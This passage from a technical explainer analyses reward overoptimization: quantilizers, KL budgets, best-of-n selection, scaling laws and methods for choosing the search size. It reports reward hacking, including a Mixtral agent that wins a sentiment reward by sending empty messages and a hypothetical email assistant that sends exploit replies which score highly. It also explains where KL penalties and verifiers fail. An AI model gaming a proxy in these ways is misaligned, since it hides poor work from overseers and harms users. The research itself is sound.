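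An agent can exploit this uncertainty by waiting for the event and then behaving as the altered programs predict. The switch adds at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence. This bound doesn't grow with the time the agent spends maximizing afterwards, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to more of the same behaviour. With a 20-bit instruction, switching for good adds at most about 14 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans would be far more restricted. If the predictor assigned the switch a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, the quantilizer would make it at most once in 100,000 times.

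More training data helps very slowly. In the theorem, its only effect is to raise the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous collections of driving data.

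No real system is an ideal predictor, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in a language model. An agent built on Mixtral-8x7B played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens and, by design, couldn't exceed it.

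The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silent turns and very little on later ones, because by then the base model assigned silence a high probability. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it did the same only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model used to compare pairs of transcripts, rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

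A budget of 10 nats lets an agent do something in every conversation that its base model does in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from real people's than from the base model's. A tenfold ratio cap on whole conversations would have limited behaviour that rare to about one conversation in 2,200. Cohen and colleagues also found that when conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the share of empty replies was at least as large, even though the budget per token was smaller. Engineers who track only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

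The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, and the agent exploited the base model's tendency to continue a simple pattern, as the proof describes. But nothing catastrophic happened. The theorem also concerns reward-maximizing behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, and the silence wasn't simple for that reason.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so limiting the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the person. The same would be true of a ratio cap. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask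 for help. Under the theory's assumptions, requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model.

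## What happens as best-of-n searches harder?

Best-of-n samples n drafts from a base distribution and sends the one with the highest proxy score. When n is 1, it does no selecting, and as n grows without limit, it approaches the highest-scoring draft the base distribution can produce. An engineer can therefore move from a bounded search towards the proxy's optimum by raising n, and measure the true value of the replies along the way. Raising n doesn't change the base distribution, the proxy or the rule for choosing, so any change in the replies comes from the extra search. Training isolates the effect of search less cleanly, because each step also changes the model that writes the next drafts.

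### How far can n drafts move the assistant?

Suppose a draft has probability p under the base distribution. The assistant can send it only if it turns up among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n × p. No draft therefore becomes more than n times as likely as before. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of sending draft x when no two drafts have the same score:

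F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

Here F(x) is the chance that a random draft scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula works because the best of n drafts scores no higher than x only if all n of them do.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that when every individual draft is very rare, the formula simplifies and best-of-n multiplies a draft's probability by n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(x) is the share of drafts that x beats. With n at 10, a draft at the very top of the ranking becomes ten times as likely, one that beats 90% of drafts becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely. Best-of-ten therefore makes no draft more than ten times as likely, which is the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer's and gives the same bound on expected harm.

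The same factor gives the KL divergence, which is the average of its logarithm over the drafts the assistant sends. If u is the share of the base distribution that the winning draft beats, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Largest possible increase in a draft's probability | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
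| 10 | 10 times | 1.40 |
| 100 | 100 times | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 |

Drawing ten times as many drafts moves best-of-n only about 2.3 nats further from the base model, so moving far from the base this way is slow and takes a lot of compute.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time as n grows. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula keeps growing. The formula is close to exact when the n drafts rarely repeat one another, as with long texts. It overestimates the divergence for the email assistant at very large n, because the exploits all have the same score. With 10,000 drafts, the assistant sends an exploit practically every time, which puts it 6.9 nats from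 the base, whereas the formula gives 8.2.

### The email assistant's best reply

With the original proxy, the assistant sends an exploit whenever at least one turns up, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it sends the best of n ordinary drafts, worth n/(n + 1) on average. The average true value of its replies is

0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1) − 10 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| n | Chance of sending an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
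|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −6.0 |

True value peaks at nine drafts. On average, the ninth draft improves the best ordinary reply by 0.0111, while the risk that it is an exploit lowers true value by 0.0109. The tenth draft improves the reply by only 0.0091, and the risk lowers true value by about as much as before. With 46 or more drafts, the assistant serves customers worse than if it sent its first draft. The proxy score rises throughout, so an engineer who sees only that score can't tell that true value has peaked.

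If exploits were ten times rarer, at one draft in 10,000, the best n would only rise about threefold, to 29. By then, each extra draft improves the best ordinary reply so little that even a tiny risk of an exploit outweighs the gain.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit that scored 1.01 would do as much harm as one that scored 2 million. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, would push the model much harder towards the second exploit than the first.

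A search with a large n also depends on a small part of the ranking. With 64 drafts, nearly half the replies come from the top 1% of the base distribution, so a reward model can rank the other 99% perfectly and still pick the wrong draft about half the time. Testing at small n doesn't rule this out. An engineer who tried every n up to 9 would see the email assistant improve at each step, but Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of samples can guarantee further improvement once n exceeds the number of samples.

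### A gold model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on this question in 2022, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true value at many different n would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the answers.

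The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain R in gold score was close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. They chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then tested it on new data with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the start, and it predicted the results well.

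The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, and return to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. The decline is much gentler than the email assistant's because the wrongly favoured answers in this experiment were mostly poor rather than disastrous.

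Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimization could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did before its gold score peaked and began to fall. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be far too tight or too loose for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

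The experiment also cast doubt on the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. Adding one to reinforcement learning let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty only made training converge at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and his co-authors warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

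Independent, normally distributed errors would have slowed the gains but not reversed them, so the researchers attribute the reversal mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was a sponge, which is correct. With between 100 and 1,000 answers, the proxy preferred one about a tornado, and with 30,000 it chose one about a pothole. The scores were:

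| Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| Pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The riddle also shows a limit of the method, since the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model, but doesn't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want.

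### Does the same curve appear elsewhere?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They again found that gains grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence until the proxy's training data limited them. Other researchers have changed the training method, the judge or the task.

*Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first building a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two relatives on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and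 then fell as models moved further from their starting point, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. With a loose penalty, models often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a formula like the one for best-of-n fitted them about as well. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once. The largest overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries didn't remove the decline. Direct training still fits a model to a limited set of preferences, so the model can learn the wrong thing from them.

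A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. They rated the writers with a gold judge, another language model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered immediately reached the higher peak gold rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501, while a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not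 have caused the difference in results.

For problems with checkable answers, researchers don't need a gold model at all. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. A contest between typical answers decides what happens at small n, and a contest between extreme ones decides what happens at large n. This gives four patterns:

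| Which usually scores higher in a random pair? | Which dominates the highest scores? | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls |

If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the third pattern occurs when correct answers have the higher average and incorrect ones the wider spread. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

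n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose a reward model's scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for incorrect answers have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about 7 answers if the incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A modest change in the spread of scores for incorrect answers can therefore make a useful search harmful.

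Yano and colleagues used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. As n grew, accuracy usually rose far more slowly than it would have with a perfect selector, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

Declines seem less common in smaller searches. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two answers and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 32. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always lead to overoptimization with a few dozen answers, though these results don't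 cover searches over thousands.

### When the first extra draft does harm

So far, a small search has mostly looked safe because the errors were rare. Wahi gives an exact example in which a search of two is already worse than none. A model has five possible outputs, and two proxies score them:

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
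| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A mainly overrates the two rarest outputs. Proxy B overrates the most common one, which is worthless, and is nearly right about everything else. Because the example is so small, the formula from Beirami and colleagues gives the average true value at every n:

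| n | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | almost 0 |

With proxy A, true value follows the usual pattern as best-of-n draws more outputs, rising to a peak at eight and then falling. With proxy B, true value starts falling at the second output. A single draw returns output a 50% of the time, and the better of two draws returns it 75% of the time.

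KL divergence does not predict this. Choosing the best of two outputs by proxy B moves only 0.17 nats from the base but reduces value by over 40%, while choosing the best of eight by proxy A moves 1.1 nats and more than doubles value. As with a quantilizer, a small search budget provides little protection if the bad output was already common in the base.

Some real reward models behave like proxy B. In three of the six coding combinations that Gui and colleagues flagged, accuracy was highest with no selection. Selecting from 32 answers lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points with each of two reward models of about 7 billion parameters, and by 8 points with one of 340 billion. Errors of this kind are easier to find. Proxy B's mistake appears in half of the model's ordinary outputs, whereas someone would have to read about 200 random outputs to find one example of output e.

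### Robots that choose among candidate actions

Poor choices by best-of-n are often more dangerous in robots than in text, because a robot can hit someone's hand. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on simulated robot arms in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A trained model receives a view of the scene and an instruction, then generates n short sequences of movements. A *verifier* simulates each sequence five steps ahead and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the process repeats. The 60 test cases involved gripping objects correctly, passing things to people, and avoiding obstacles and hands.

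The researchers put errors only into the verifier and left the robot and its surroundings unchanged. In one version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They raised n in stages from 1 to 75 and ran each case ten times. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

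They also tried *soft selection*, which picks among the 75 candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(k × score/σ). Here σ is the typical spread of the scores, and a larger k favours high scores more strongly. The soft-selection results below use a separate value of k for each error, one that did well in the tests.

| Verifier | Safe completions, best of 75 | Episodes with a violation, best of 75 | Safe completions, soft selection | Episodes with a violation, soft selection |
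|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. So, averaged over all cases, searching with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than not searching. The main drawback was missing the safety improvement that an accurate verifier would have provided.

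In some cases, searching over more candidates made results much worse, which the averages don't show. On the hardest tasks near people, with the simulated arm too strong, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and episodes with a violation rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a soda can with noisy positions, completions fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. When it had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures are based on ten episodes each. The decline near people persisted, however, when they increased runs per task from 10 to 18.

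To find the cause, they looked for actions that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a rule in an accurate simulation. A filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can't remove such actions. They took saved decisions with noisy positions, discarded every candidate that looked unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which none looked safe, which may account for part of the rise. But unsafe choices also became more common with the other two errors, rising from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

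The robot also chooses up to 40 times per episode, so it has the same problem as a quantilizer that picks a message part by part. With 75 candidates for each choice, a complete sequence of actions could in principle become 75⁴⁰ times as likely as it would be without the search.

Soft selection improved results by a few percentage points, because one overrated candidate no longer decided the outcome. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance could explain part of the gain. No single value of k was best for every error and both measures, and a very low value lost most of the benefit of searching. The researchers also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress to suit each error. This helped a little when the arm was too strong and made both measures worse when the arm was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety no weight, and both safe completions and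 violations went up.

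## Can the right amount of search be set in advance?

The email assistant does best with nine drafts, but calculating that number required knowing exactly how common exploits are and how much harm they do. An engineer who sets the number in a real specification knows neither. Researchers have tried to derive it from the amount of data used to train the reward model, or to estimate it from drafts whose true value somebody has checked.

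### A limit from the amount of data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxies on datasets of different sizes but found no simple rule linking the size to the best amount of search. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model, similar to the one Marklund and colleagues used to study catastrophes. Each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant. The designers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, and their policy may move K nats from a base policy that ignores quality. On average, no policy can then improve on the base by more than

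σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base. If f is t times the improvement in true value, for any positive t, this gives

improvement ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

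The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only about 2pM of those are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so picking one of them gives an average result. The policy can therefore at most find the best of about 2pM responses. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

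Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Suppose p is 1% and the designers have 100,000 comparisons. The second limit is then 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 5,400 drafts. The improvement can't exceed 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many drafts but raise the maximum improvement only to 4.5σ.

Nobody knows p for a real assistant, which makes these numbers less useful than they look. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the rule would allow about 550 drafts. The paper also proves that some dataset and proxy achieve a gain of the same general form, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). In the example, this guarantee stops growing at 1.5 nats, or about 11 drafts.

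The theory also explains why improvement levels off, but not why it reverses. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true value given the data, and searching harder with such a proxy never lowers true value on average. Real proxies can have errors that their data never corrected. If engineers had trained the email assistant's original and repaired proxies on the same number of comparisons, the rule would set the same budget for both, although the best n is nine for the original and unlimited for the repaired proxy.

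In their experiment, the 70-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. A formula based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% when random noise changed a third of the labels. Using log M instead worked about as well for the smallest proxies. The researchers used the gold model to find each peak, so the experiment shows how the peak rises with more data but doesn't test whether their rule for K would have found it.

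### Finding the peak from graded drafts

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a sample of drafts that have both a proxy score and a true score, because proxy scores alone can't show where true value peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues first ask whether average true value has a single peak as n grows. They conclude that it changes direction at most once, provided that raising n shifts probability steadily up the proxy's ranking, so that the higher a draft ranks, the more it gains. Best-of-n meets this condition. Average true value can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

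They state that average true value changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows, for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose that drafts between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking are worth 1, as are those in the top 0.1%, and that all others are worth 0. The average true value of the top-ranked draft is then 0.30 with one draft, 0.39 with two, 0.03 with thirty and 0.63 with a thousand, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. The email assistant meets this condition, because true value rises with the score until the score reaches the range where the exploits are.

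Their method, HedgeTune, converts each proxy score into a rank u between 0 and 1 and looks for the n at which

∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true value of drafts at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which average true value changes as n grows. For the email assistant it reaches zero at 8.6, which rounds to nine.

The method works only if the graded sample contains exploits. If people grade 500 of the assistant's drafts, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none. With 5,000 drafts, the chance falls to 0.7%. When the sample contains no exploits, true value appears to rise with every extra draft, so the method sets no limit on the number of drafts.

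Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a larger reward model's scores as true value. In some runs, the proxy disagreed with the larger model so badly that it was best not to select at all. They also propose drawing a random number of drafts, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and returning the highest-scoring one. If proxy scores are evenly spread, this comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential formula's policy with the same average score. Engineers can therefore closely approximate the optimum of the KL-penalized objective without training, though they still have to choose the average number of drafts.

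### Is best-of-n the wrong method?

Other researchers would replace best-of-n instead of tuning it. In 2025, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues analysed the average true value of the selected answer, assuming that the proxy's average squared error is small on the base model's ordinary outputs. This assumption still allows large errors on very rare answers, because they add little to the average error. They found that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with an ideal n, although it is optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

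Huang and colleagues proposed inference-time pessimism, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes it as multiplying each answer's base probability by an amount proportional to its score. The multiplier for an exploit that scores 2 is then twice that for an ordinary draft that scores 1, compared with 148 times under the exponential formula with λ = 5. With the proportional rule, the email assistant would send an exploit in 0.4% of replies. Its average reply would be worth 0.62 however many drafts it could read, well below the 0.80 it gets from the best of nine.

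Block reached a more favourable verdict on best-of-n in a later paper. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by its *win-rate*, the chance that its answer is better than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the proxy's error ε in the same way, as the share of random pairs that it ranks wrongly. Up to a constant factor, the win-rate of best-of-n falls short of any chosen rival policy's by at most

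n × ε × log(1/ε) + the loss from searching too little.

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal in the worst case among methods that only sample and score answers. They argue that win-rate suits language models because people usually train and test reward models on comparisons, which give no absolute measure of quality.

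The best number of drafts for the email assistant depends heavily on the measure used to choose it. The assistant's original proxy misranks only 0.2% of random pairs. Its win-rate is 89% with nine drafts and peaks at 94% with 31. With 31 drafts, 3% of its replies are exploits and its average reply is worth 0.63. An engineer who tuned n by win-rate would therefore use more than three times as many drafts as they should. The win-rate would be the same even if an exploit were worth −1,000, because it counts every loss equally.

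Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. An answer that opens with a superficial refusal and then gives dangerous instructions may beat one that gives them immediately, but both are unsafe. They also calculated the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to this limit, while three common training methods did considerably worse. This supports best-of-n only as a way to raise a given score.

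Sriraman and Block also offer a variant that lets engineers draw more answers without searching harder. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M at 10 and N at 1,000, the email assistant picks at random from its best hundred drafts, and its replies are worth about 0.84. Drawing a million drafts would barely change that figure. Designers must still choose M, but they no longer have to revise it when computing gets cheaper.

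### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A budget would matter less if engineers could lower the scores of exploits before selecting an answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try this in *From Curiosity to Caution* by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those in its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result. They call the method *caution* because it reverses a technique that rewards game-playing agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

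A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three reasoning tests, and the researchers selected from up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n, reward model alone | Accuracy at n = 512, reward model alone | Accuracy at n = 512, reward model with penalty | Accuracy at n = 512, penalty alone |
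|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, but accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak of 82.6%. On the two harder tests, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model.

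In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to format, since the wrong solution didn't present its answer in the required way. The penalty might miss an exploit in an ordinary format and might lower the rank of an unusually good answer.

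Training the small network requires only prompts and the model's own answers, not true values. The penalty also needs a weight, and in a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The researchers needed the correct answers to measure this difference. The method therefore replaces the choice of n with the choice of a weight, although a fairly wide range of weights worked.

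Hsu and colleagues instead adjust the selection rule for each prompt, using only the proxy scores. Their method selects more cautiously when many answers score close to the maximum, and more aggressively when high scores are rare. They report gains over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. But the email assistant's exploits are rare answers with high scores, so this method might make the assistant more likely to send them.

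### Estimating n from one grade per prompt

HedgeTune needs many graded answers, which a company may not have. The company is more likely to have records of the single answer it sent each customer and how well that answer worked. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such records to estimate what best-of-n would have achieved.

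They draw extra answers to each prompt to see where the recorded answer ranks. If it beats 90% of them, for example, best-of-10 would make it 3.9 times as likely, so they give its grade a weight of 3.9. They combine these weighted grades with a model's predictions so that the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are wrong.

Large values of n give nearly all the weight to a few answers. In a test with 3,973 graded answers, the estimate for n = 256 was only about as reliable as one from 25 equally weighted answers. Choosing the n with the highest estimate can therefore favour one whose estimate is too high by chance, which is the optimizer's curse again. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a safer rule that selects among answers only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero, and otherwise sends the first answer.

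They tested both rules on GSM8K with several language models and two reward models, OASST and Skywork. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending the first answer.

| Language model and reward model | Best of 256 | n with the highest estimate | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
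| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |

For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, any selection lowered accuracy. Choosing the highest estimate did harm in 73% of repeated trials. The safer rule did harm in 14%, although the researchers had designed it to do so in at most about 5%. They attribute the excess to confidence intervals that were too narrow at large n. The safer rule also gave up about 3 points with Gemma and Skywork, where a large search helped a lot.

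The three OASST rows show why a value of n chosen for one system may not suit another. All three use the same questions and reward model, but a search with n = 256 helps one language model and harms the other two. An engineer who replaces the language model has to estimate n again, using new grades.

### What happens when the search is repeated?

Even a well-chosen n limits only one round of search. Drawing many drafts for every reply takes a lot of compute, and Khalaf and colleagues cite several projects that instead train a model to imitate best-of-n. If the imitation is perfect and engineers then apply best-of-10 to the new model, the total search exceeds the original limit.

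If a share F of the original model's drafts fall below some rank, the best of ten falls below it with probability F¹⁰. A single draft from the imitating model has the same probability. The best of ten such drafts therefore falls below the rank with probability

(F¹⁰)¹⁰ = F¹⁰⁰,

which is exactly what the best of a hundred original drafts would do. A third round is equivalent to the best of a thousand. The email assistant's average reply would be worth 0.80 after one round, −0.06 after two and −6.0 after three, although every round kept to the limit of ten.

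Adding up the KL divergence from each round can understate this growth. If drafts rarely repeat, each round's replies are 1.40 nats from the model that wrote that round's drafts. After three rounds, the replies are 5.91 nats from the original model, more than the 4.2 nats given by adding the rounds together. Selection also compounds with a quantilizer. If engineers train a model to imitate random draws from the top tenth of drafts, the top tenth of the new model's drafts is the top 1% of the original's.

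Checking the replies between rounds can stop the growth in exploits. After one round, 1% of the email assistant's replies are exploits. If reviewers remove 90% of these before training the next model, that model writes exploits about once in a thousand drafts, as the original did. The next round only raises the rate back to 1%, while the ordinary drafts keep improving. With best-of-100, reviewers would have to catch 99% of exploits to bring the rate back down to one in a thousand.

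### Changing the reference model

Engineers who train with a KL penalty face a similar choice at each new stage of training. They can keep measuring distance from the original model, or use the latest model as the new reference. Switching lets them build on what the latest model has learned, but it also removes the penalty for how far that model has already moved from the original.

Under the exponential formula, a second stage that uses the first stage's result as its reference, with the same reward model and λ, has the same effect as doubling λ in a single stage. With λ = 1 in each stage, the email assistant's replies are worth 0.54 after one stage, 0.08 after three and −3.8 after five. If the engineers keep the original reference, a second stage has the same optimum as the first. A specification that limits the distance to, say, 5 nats is therefore incomplete unless it names the model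 to measure from.

Using a new reward model at each stage changes the calculation because the scores add up, so an exploit gets a boost from every reward model it fools. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the result of combining several reward models approaches that of a perfect one if their errors are unbiased, but the problem remains if the models share errors.

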